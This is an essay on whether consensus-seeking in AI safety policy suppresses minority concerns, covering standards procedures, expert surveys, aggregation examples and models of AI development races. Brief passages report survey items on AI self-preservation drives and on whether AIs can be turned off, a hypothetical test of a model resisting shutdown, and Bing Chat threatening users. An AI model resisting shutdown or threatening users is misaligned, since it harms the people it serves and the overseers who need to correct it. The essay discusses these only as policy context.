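# Consensus and dissent in AI safety policy: whether seeking agreement suppresses minority safety concerns

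## What consensus and suppressed dissent mean in AI safety policy

Governments, companies and researchers working on AI risks often try to agree on a common text, such as a technical standard, an expert report or a summit declaration. Critics ask whether the search for agreement pushes minority safety concerns aside for reasons unrelated to their merits. During Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, which focused on dangers to humanity as a whole, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

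Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the remark as a challenge to the summit's framing and traces it to a disagreement about what "safety" means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used the word for harms from ordinary use, including discrimination. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt mainly with AI models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different groups to work together on it without agreeing on its meaning. That looseness makes a joint text easier to sign, but the signatories may have agreed on little of substance.

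### Agreement as a finding and as a procedure

"Consensus" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. As a finding, it is wide agreement among experts that a claim is true, as when climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. As a procedure, it is a decision rule under which a text passes if no important party keeps opposing it, even if some parties don't fully agree with it.

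Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that researchers can agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe, so agreement alone does not establish knowledge. In AI, it is also unclear whether there is a scientific consensus to draw on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a 2025 position paper, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, take charge of forming scientific consensus for policymakers to use. One objection the paper answers is that the AI community is too fragmented for the attempt to be worthwhile.

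The standard definition of consensus as a procedure comes from ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important section of the interests involved. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Nottingham (2024) notes in *Consensus in Internet Standards* that EU Regulation 1025/2012, on standardisation, uses nearly the same wording. The definition therefore also bears on the European committee that writes AI standards.

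The definition does not require unanimity, and the rules for applying it require much less. Under the current ISO/IEC procedural directives (2026), a committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. If it does not, the leadership records the objection in the minutes and proceeds. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, and the objectors have a right to be heard and to appeal but no veto. Later, the national standards bodies vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. For example, if thirty participating members vote, a draft can pass with 23 votes for and 7 against.

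Other bodies define consensus differently. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, 51% of a working group is not enough for "rough consensus", and the chair judges when the group has reached it. The World Wide Web Consortium defines consensus as the absence of sustained objection from anyone, although its chairs can record a decision despite dissent when a group is stuck. None of these rules measures how many members think the text is right, so someone who has merely stopped objecting counts the same as someone who is convinced.

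### Who the minorities are

Whether a concern belongs to a minority depends on the body that is deciding. Three broad groups have each been outnumbered somewhere.

One camp thinks humans may lose control of advanced AI and possibly go extinct. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from September 2026, calls its members "safetyists" and includes among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Their worries dominated the 2023 summit but have much less influence on the US government. President Trump has rejected the 2026 calls for a slowdown, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

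A different group, usually labelled AI ethics, is most concerned with discrimination, the exploitation of workers and mass surveillance. One of its best-known members is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Harris made this group's case with her question, at a meeting focused on the safetyists' fears.

Others think catastrophic risk is overstated. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* mentions Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and has spent years dismissing their warnings of existential danger. Some who hold this view regard AI as a powerful but normal technology, while accelerationists want it built faster. Sceptics are scarce among AI safety researchers, but the investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, has considerable influence in the White House, so an opinion that is a dissent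 among researchers can also be government policy.

AI ethics researchers and researchers worried about extinction accuse each other of suppression in similar terms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures and sharp criticism from researchers who thought it neglected the harms AI was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects grievances from both sides. Ethics researchers complained that others disregarded their expertise, that some of their careers had suffered because they raised algorithmic harms, and that talk of extinction drew money and attention away from those harms. Researchers worried about extinction complained that they were met with insults instead of arguments, such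 as accusations of fearmongering and pseudo-religion, and that they were punished socially and professionally for speaking in good faith.

Bristow and colleagues also warn against taking the two camps too literally. Both want regulation and distrust the companies, and people within each camp disagree about issues such as whether developers should release powerful models openly. Seating one person from each camp on a committee therefore does not ensure that it covers the range of opinion.

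A survey in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some idea of that range. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Roughly 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and six of these appear below, slightly shortened. In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

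| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
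| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The 77% and the 43% add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk and that the risk is overstated. Those views are compatible, but the size of the sceptical minority depends on the question. It looks small on the first statement and close to half on the third.

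Field sorts the answers into two clusters, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent, and suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Familiarity with the term correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Scepticism may also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions barely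 changed, but a short text is a weak test of what years of reading might do.

The survey has other limits. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The safety researchers, whose averages stand out most, numbered about ten, and most came from a single fellowship programme. The answers also predate the AI incidents and public quarrels of 2026. The survey is good evidence that experts were divided, but it doesn't reliably show in what proportions.

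### What can happen to a minority concern

The most direct outcome is exclusion, where the people who hold a concern are absent from the discussion or have no vote. Under ISO/IEC rules, user groups and scientific societies can join a committee's work as "liaison" organisations. Their comments get the same treatment as those of national bodies, but liaison organisations cannot vote.

Dilution occurs when a concern raised during negotiations reaches the final text, but in a form weak enough for its opponents to accept. Nottingham describes an example from QUIC, an internet transport protocol. Some network operators wanted it to reveal information about traffic, while privacy advocates, among others, did not. They compromised on a single signal, the "spin bit", that each implementer could leave out. Neither side was enthusiastic. Such a compromise may be fine for a technical feature, but a safety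 requirement loses most of its value if companies can leave it out.

Masking occurs when a group's members still disagree but their publications don't reveal it. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) examines how a group of scientists who had to agree on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation weighed the advantages of consensus, and how worries about their credibility and authority influenced them. Masking can take little effort. A panel with the same spread of opinion as in Field's figures could truthfully announce that 77% of its members want researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risk, and leave out the 43% who think the risk is overstated.

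Self-censorship suppresses a concern before anyone hears it. Martin (2014), in *Dissent in science*, calls it a secondary effect of reprisals, in which scientists see a colleague lose a grant or a job and then avoid the subject. He thinks it may matter more than the reprisals themselves because it is more pervasive and goes unrecognised. It is also the hardest outcome to document. A chair who hears no objection can mistake the silence for agreement.

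Normalising, the least familiar of the five, means rewording or absorbing an objection until it counts as dealt with and no longer affects the decision. Suppose a committee member objects that a draft would allow the release of a model before anyone has tested whether it resists being shut down. The editor adds that developers "should consider appropriate testing" and marks the comment as resolved. The draft still permits such a release, but raising the objection again now looks like obstruction. Dilution may have occurred as well, but normalising goes further because the objection no longer counts as open.

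The last ballot in the ISO/IEC process may be a real case. The rules bar technical changes at that stage, and the secretariat records every comment as "noted for future consideration" and keeps it for the next review. This may just be orderly procedure, since committees must respond to comments on earlier drafts. It becomes normalising if someone later cites the note as proof that the committee dealt with the concern.

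### Outargued or suppressed

All five outcomes leave a concern with less influence than its holders wanted. That is not wrong in itself, because most objections to most documents deserve to fail. A concern was outargued if it lost on the evidence, and suppressed if it lost for another reason, such as exclusion, pressure or the need for a common text.

This notion is wider than the one scholars of science tend to use. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, reserves "suppression" for discrediting or silencing a scientist or a claim in ways that violate the norms of scientific practice. A committee chair who drops a sound objection to meet a deadline may not violate any norm, but the objection was still dropped for a reason unrelated to its merits. The wider notion is more useful for policy, as long as nobody mistakes it for an accusation of misconduct.

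Suppression also doesn't make a concern correct. Delborne cites research on paranormal psychology, whose proponents often met a double standard when they sought publication and funding, but that doesn't show that telepathy is real.

In practice the two cases look much alike. Martin observes that institutions sometimes use the same measures against dissidents as against people whose work is poor. He suggests checking whether the trouble began soon after the person spoke out, whether peers with a similar record were treated the same way, and whether other dissidents in the field were too. The comparison with peers, which he calls the double standard test, applies fairly well to committees, where it means checking whether members asked for more proof of one risk than of another. Even if they clearly did, that would not prove suppression, because, as Delborne concedes, it can be rational to demand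 more evidence for a claim that would overturn a great deal.

In AI policy, a committee may set aside a concern about catastrophe without anyone having refuted it, because nobody can produce decisive evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened. Each side will then describe the result differently. Many of the disputes are also partly about values. Harris's question, for example, amounted to a claim about whose injuries should count, which no study could prove wrong. When a body sets such a claim aside, the most we can ask is whether it considered the claim seriously and gave reasons.

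Those reasons are often missing from the record. Minutes may show that somebody objected without explaining why the objection failed. Under Internet Engineering Task Force guidance, which Nottingham quotes with approval, whoever declares rough consensus must give the objector a reasoned explanation of why the group is not accommodating the concern. An outsider can check such an explanation against the evidence. Without one, the outsider has to rely on circumstances like those on Martin's list.

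## The case that seeking consensus suppresses safety concerns

People who distrust consensus think that it regularly weakens warnings about AI, and their argument has five steps:

1. A body that advises governments or sets rules has to produce one text.
2. Its members keep the statements that all of them can accept.
3. They disagree most about risks that are severe but uncertain, so they soften or drop what they had to say about those.
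4. Readers find little about such risks and conclude that they are small.
5. Later decisions start from the text, and anyone who thinks a risk is larger has to prove it.

This argument is more plausible than one about censorship because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. But it fails if any step is wrong, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### Why experts speak with one voice

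In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty observes that committee members often "jointly accept" a position, meaning they agree to stand behind it in public whatever each of them believes. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), a paper about a planned network of radio telescopes for imaging black holes, similarly distinguishes believing a claim, which commits a scientist to its truth, from accepting it on behalf of a group, which may not.

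Beatty considers two reasons experts might hide disagreement. The first is paternalistic. Experts may think the public is better off with a single answer, much as parents may settle their differences in private for the children's sake. The second is self-protection, since experts who contradict each other in public invite people to wonder whether any of them knows the answer. A field without a good track record may need a united front to win the public's confidence. People who forecast AI catastrophes are in this position because they have no past catastrophes to point to.

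*Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, asks whether we should infer that experts who hide their disagreements know less than they pretend. The discussion below the post rejects a kinder explanation, that committees leave out disagreements to avoid boring people, because disagreements are newsworthy. A panel that believes in a danger may have a more respectable motive for hiding its disagreement about the details, which is to prevent others from using it as an excuse for doing nothing. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* notes that politicians and lobbyists often use a lack of consensus to undermine scientific findings.

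Beatty's example is the radiation panel that the US National Academy of Sciences convened in the 1950s, when fallout from bomb tests was causing alarm. James Crow, a geneticist on the panel, later described its main disagreement, and *Of Epistemes and Insects* retells his account. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes mutations, wanted to estimate how far mutations would reduce people's survival and reproduction over all future generations. Many of his colleagues thought it misleading to equate human welfare with Darwinian fitness. The panel settled on a text that used Muller's argument alongside others.

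The panel's technical report of June 1956 masked only some of this. The panel stressed that all geneticists reached the same basic conclusions by different routes, but also reported that some geneticists did not find one of its calculations very meaningful, and that six of its sixteen members had made that calculation. Most of the six estimated that if every American received a dose of 10 roentgens, about five million new mutations would be passed on to the next generation, and they thought the true figure might be ten times higher or lower.

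The Academy also issued a version for the public, which attracted far more attention. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) quotes letters from 1960 in which four panel members complained that the panel had never approved this version. One said an editor from Scientific American had written it. The panel's chair, the mathematician Warren Weaver, had accepted it in a hurry, apparently because the Academy wanted to publish on the same day as a British report. The public version described human mutations with observable effects as "universally harmful", which Muller called an "unpardonable overstatement".

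Calabrese and Giordano are not neutral, since they want the Academy to retract the report, which helped establish the linear model of radiation risk, under which any dose does harm in proportion to its size. They also suggest that members kept quiet because Weaver had promised to seek research money for geneticists, but they concede that this is speculation. Still, all four letters say explicitly that the panel had not checked the text.

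So a common text can differ greatly from the views of its supposed authors, but this one exaggerated the danger. The geneticists complained that the public version made mutations look worse than they believed, which happened because of a deadline and an outside writer, without any bargaining among the members. The usual example of a text that understates a danger is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's treatment of sea-level rise. The third step of the argument therefore describes a tendency at best. Whether a text understates or overstates a danger depends on who drafts it and under what pressure.

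Bargaining doesn't always shrink a text. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) points out that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered harms in housing, work and education as well as technical protocols for the most advanced models. Each camp got its own passages, which is possible with a list of topics but harder with a probability or a dose limit, where negotiators have to agree on one figure or admit that they could not.

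### One expert against nine

Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, goes further than Beatty and argues that groups often should not aim at consensus. In *Groupthink versus the Wisdom of Crowds* (2006), she draws on studies of businesses in which the pressure to agree led groups to suppress relevant information. She thinks combining people's separate judgments can produce better decisions than having them discuss an issue until everyone agrees. While John Stuart Mill valued dissent for the debate it provokes, Solomon values it because dissenters often have data or insights that are lost when a group settles on one view.

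Suppose a committee has ten experts' estimates of the probability of a disaster. Nine are 1% and one is 30%. The disaster would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution that fully prevents it would cost 20, so the precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 2%. Below, the estimates stay the same and only the committee's method of combining them changes.

| Method | Probability | Expected loss without the precaution | Decision |
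|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 10 | Skip the precaution |
| Geometric mean of the odds | about 1.4% | about 14 | Skip the precaution |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.9% | 39 | Take the precaution |

A committee that looks for a figure everyone can accept will probably end up near 1%, since nine of the ten experts already hold that view. If the committee reports only that figure, a government will skip a precaution it might have taken had it known that the tenth expert disagreed.

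One objection to using the arithmetic mean is that a single badly calibrated expert can drive policy. If nine experts answer 1%, any answer above 11% from the tenth pushes the mean over the threshold. An expert who is always alarmed would do this every time, and one who knows how the committee combines its figures could do it on purpose. The geometric mean of odds, in the middle row of the table, strengthens the objection. Many forecasters prefer it, partly because a single high estimate has less influence on it, and it leads to skipping the precaution, as the median does, so the arithmetic mean is not the only reasonable way to combine the estimates.

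One reply is to give the dissenter less weight. In this example, the precaution remains worthwhile, though barely, even if the committee trusts the tenth expert only a third as much as each of the others. But someone has to choose the weight, and for a disaster that has never happened there is no record of past predictions to base it on. It would be better to show the government the disagreement and the reasons for it, because a reader who sees only "about 1%" cannot judge how seriously to take the 30%. That estimate deserves a lot of weight if the tenth expert has seen a worrying test result that the others haven't, and much less if the expert has read the same papers and is simply more pessimistic.

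Masking does no damage when the median and the mean lead to the same decision. In this example, they lead to different decisions only if the precaution costs between 10 and 39. If the disaster cost 100,000, the median would justify spending far more than 20. People who fear extinction say the losses are that large, and if so, their argument doesn't depend on the tenth expert's estimate. Their dispute with sceptics is mostly about how much the precaution would cost and whether anyone can estimate the probability at all.

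Solomon's preference for combining separate judgments has critics. *Collective Intelligence*, a paper on deliberating groups, calls simple aggregation a poor substitute for deliberation except in limited circumstances. In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) use a probabilistic model to compare groups that vote with and without talking first. They find that talking usually helps, with four kinds of exception. Groups that vote without discussion count widely shared evidence too many times and neglect that some members have better evidence than others. Both could be true of the ten experts. The nine may all rely on the same reassuring study, so a vote would count that study nine times and the worrying test result once.

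This is a good argument for discussion, but not for requiring agreement at the end. The experts could talk, revise their estimates and then publish all ten. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* describes a related idea from the philosophy of science, "transient diversity", in which a community keeps several options open until it has tested them well enough to settle on one. For AI catastrophes, sufficient testing may be a long way off. Research on groupthink and on group members' failure to share information is relevant to how well real committees keep options open.

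### Silence and the burden of proof

The claim that readers take a committee's silence about a risk to mean that the risk is low is the least well supported of the five. The committee may have thought the risk small, failed to agree about it, or never discussed it, so a careful reader would not assume it was small. Busy officials may assume so anyway, but that is a guess. The 1956 case shows only that readers notice what a text contains. Within days of the public version's release, a news item in the journal Science reported that "all radiation is harmful".

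There is better evidence that a text becomes the baseline for later work. After the 1956 report, President Eisenhower moved the assessment of radiation risks to a new Federal Radiation Council, which adopted the linear model and took many of its advisers from the panel. When the Academy prepared a second report in 1960, a staff member copied the "universally harmful" sentence from the public version into the draft. The four letter-writers objected and the Academy removed it, but it took panel members to get that change, and the 1956 public version stayed uncorrected.

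In AI policy, the dispute over the burden of proof has mostly been about the phrase "evidence-based". Transformer, a publication on AI and politics, noted a sudden increase in calls for evidence-based policy in 2024. Many came from people who doubted that AI could cause catastrophes and who opposed SB 1047, the California bill on mass-casualty risks. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy needs evidence but argues that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

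Their main reason is that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a language model's openly hostile statements about a group, but any subtler biases are harder to detect. New kinds of failure leave no evidence until they occur. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. And much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded. A committee that keeps only well-evidenced claims will tend to leave out risks that are hidden, subtle or new. This supports the third step of the argument better than the radiation panel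 does.

Casper and colleagues also think that interested parties exploit the standard, commonly by insisting on more evidence and consensus before anyone acts. They ask readers to match three quotations to the tobacco debate of 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter about SB 1047. The quotations are strikingly similar, but the similarity proves less than it seems to, because tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change are all cases in which the warning was right. Judging how much weight a plea for more evidence deserves would also require cases in which the warning was wrong and the plea sensible.

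Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because process rules produce evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Companies may object that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

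Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whose 2024 article Casper and colleagues single out for criticism, also have a reasonable answer. Their article demanded strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and it called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues reply that the article was too vague about what regulators should do, and that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies. By 2025, however, the same group was asking governments to make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and to protect outside researchers who test models. The two sides are now close, at least on process rules.

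Other critics disagree more fundamentally. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI cannot be meaningfully estimated, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. On that view, the committee in the example should discard all ten figures, including the nine low ones. This would not settle what the government should do, because skipping the precaution is also a decision, but it would remove the dissenter's strongest argument.

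Researchers worried about discrimination and researchers worried about extinction both face demands for proof. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a political adviser, who dismissed AI discrimination much as others dismissed mass casualties, saying there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. *Smokescreen*, an AI Frontiers essay on the same theme, uses both algorithmic bias and biological weapons as examples. The two groups therefore share an interest in lowering the standard of evidence for investigating a risk, though they seldom campaign together.

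### The halt advocates' version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the race to build AI that surpasses humans. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI president Nate Soares argues that people who share the institute's fear of such AI choose not to raise it in policy discussions. He calls this cowardice, referring to what they say rather than their tone.

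He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger: superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and the process could start within three years. If dinners like this are common, people withhold their warnings for fear of disapproval that may not exist, and the warnings never reach a committee that could soften them.

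Soares also blames moderation for the failure of SB 1047. He had advised its drafters, some of whom are his friends, to write openly about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The first drafts had weak enforcement, the legislature weakened it further, and the bill that Newsom vetoed more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. Soares thinks the bill's mildness undermined its message, because people who believed that everyone might die would ask for more than annual reports. He points to remarks by Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who treated AI regulation as a threat to competition in an ordinary industry.

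This is the best argument for the fourth step, that readers infer a small risk from a mild text. But it is still only an inference, since Cruz and Vance may have opposed regulation whatever the bill said. One of the drafters drew the opposite conclusion, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been watered down a little more. Soares admits that he and the drafter could each fit the same events to what they already believed, so the events don't favour either view.

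For better evidence, Soares turns to the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The drafter found the endorsements surprising too, but added that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. The sample is small and, as Soares says, partly filtered. Most of the AI professionals and elected officials he approached declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a halt. The endorsements show that blunt warnings can get a respectful hearing, but not that moderation suppressed a policy that would otherwise have passed.

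### The present-harm critics' version

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, has nearly the opposite worry. Biden's executive order and Kamala Harris's speech in London both used "safe AI" to cover present harms as well as dangers to all humanity, which pleased many campaigners against present harms. Writing two weeks later, Chen thought they were making a mistake, because a shared label affects which remedies people consider as well as which problems they discuss.

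He models his argument on one by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa about the Truman administration, which promoted racial equality as part of a "right to safety and security". The administration wanted to protect Black Americans from mobs, and it defined safety as freedom from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's view, this made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers ended up arguing about whether the police had followed procedure, and the prison system grew.

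Chen expects something similar with AI. He argues that surveillance and the declining power of workers make the technology profitable, and that campaigners who agree to present their concerns as safety issues may find that they can only ask for audits, evaluations and risk mitigation. This is normalising in the sense used earlier, because the order mentioned the campaigners' concerns and officials could therefore regard them as dealt with.

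An analogy with policing in the 1940s can show that this might happen, but not that it has. The claim has hardly been tested either, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Chen also gives little reason to think campaigners would have won stronger measures by refusing to join. They may have lacked the votes with or without a shared heading.

His argument does show that critics of consensus disagree about reporting rules. Casper and colleagues want registration and reporting rules as a way of finding out about neglected risks. These rules are close to what Chen calls bureaucracy ("standards here, reporting requirements there"), which he sees as a distraction from surveillance and labour. Soares thinks that annual reports are absurdly small next to extinction, and sees them as a sign of timidity.

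### Each camp sees the other as the consensus

Chen describes the people worried about extinction as a well-funded, well-connected group that increasingly sets the terms of debate. He draws on a then-forthcoming paper by Ahmed and colleagues, who suggest treating AI safety as a community with its own interests rather than as a concept. But Soares describes the same people as so afraid of seeming odd that they can't state their beliefs at dinner.

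Both descriptions fit some places, since someone who fears extinction from AI could be an outsider in a computer science department and hold the majority view at a safety non-profit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes David Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed the people working on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, compares the reaction to the suspicion people have of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But the field also built its own training programmes and non-profit laboratories, and found donors, often with close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with billions to give. Applications to one of the training programmes rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

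Each side also has powerful allies, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint. Soares tells his readers that the fear of extinction isn't fringe, because Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers share it. The vice president made the present-harm critics' case during an international summit, and the executive order included it. Both groups got their worries mentioned without much trouble, but neither got its remedy, a halt for those who fear extinction and limits on surveillance and employers' power for the present-harm critics. Negotiators can easily add a worry to a text, while a remedy of that size would require many of the signatories to give up a great deal. They may have rejected these remedies on the merits, since both are expensive and many informed people oppose them.

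## The case that AI safety needs consensus

Defenders of consensus usually start by pointing out that some safety measures achieve little unless competitors adopt them together. A company that stops training its most capable models may let rivals that continue take the lead, and the halt that MIRI wants would require every leading developer to stop at about the same time. These defenders also argue that governments are more likely to follow experts who agree, and that companies with something to lose can exploit disagreement or even fund it.

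### Why a developer may not pause alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is A's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would most like to pause together. But a developer that pauses alone gets nothing, so A's choice depends on the probability p that it assigns to B pausing. If A pauses, its expected payoff is 4p. If A continues, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Pausing is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. If each developer is 60% confident that the other will pause, both will continue, even though both would rather pause together.

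A pause may need more than two participants. Suppose it works only if every rival joins, and the payoffs are otherwise the same. A developer that is 90% confident that each of three rivals will pause, and treats their decisions as independent, puts the chance that all three will pause at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. This is above the two-thirds it needs, so it pauses. With four rivals the chance falls to 66%, just under two-thirds, and the developer continues. With ten, it would need to be about 96% confident in each. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, since rivals that watch each other could all pause or all continue.

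A public agreement doesn't change these payoffs, but it can raise each developer's confidence in the others. However, a developer that secretly plans to continue gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if it doesn't, so a developer gains by promising to pause whether or not it intends to. Its rival should therefore discount a bare promise. Inspections would make the promise more believable, and penalties would discourage developers from breaking it. If the penalty is 1 point, continuing yields 1 + p, and pausing is better when p exceeds 1/3. The developer with four rivals would then pause.

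All this assumes that racing ahead alone is worth less than a joint pause. If it were worth 5 instead of 3, continuing would be better however much the developer trusted its rival, and only a penalty of more than 1 point could change that. The more dangerous a developer thinks a race would be, the less it will value racing ahead. Both meanings of consensus therefore matter, because agreement among experts that the danger is real can affect what developers want, and an agreed text affects what they expect of each other.

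This argument is a weaker reason to discourage minority dissent than it may seem. A pause needs agreement only from the developers that could undermine it, and they can agree for different reasons. A researcher who publicly objects that the pause is too short gives them little reason to break it. The need for every rival to join is a bigger threat to minority concerns, because the least willing developer can refuse to join unless the measure is weakened.

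### A race in which trust is not enough

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a harsher situation. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, and a team's score is its capability minus s, so taking precautions lowers its score. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

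Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

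In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But its risk of disaster if it wins also rises by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they stay at complete safety.

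With μ set at 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race in this model more dangerous, although adding teams can reduce the danger in some versions where each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak gambles by dropping its precautions. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival drops them too.

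In the pausing game, two developers that trust each other have no reason to break their agreement. In this race, a team may gain by cutting its precautions a little even if it is certain that the others won't. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements to move teams away from this outcome, but these would need enforcement. They also suggest changing the race itself, by merging teams to leave fewer competitors and by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims to lower enmity. For teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity in a five-team race cuts the danger from 60% to 20%.

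The model's finding that knowledge of capability can be harmful complicates the case for an agreement that requires a lot of disclosure. A company could in principle reveal its precautions without revealing how close it is to winning, but a detailed safety test may well reveal both. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

The model leaves out the disagreement that matters most in AI policy, because its teams all accept that the danger is real and know how the chance of disaster depends on precautions. It also assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize. The model illustrates well how people who share a fear can still bring about what they fear, but its percentages are not forecasts.

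### Speaking to governments with one voice

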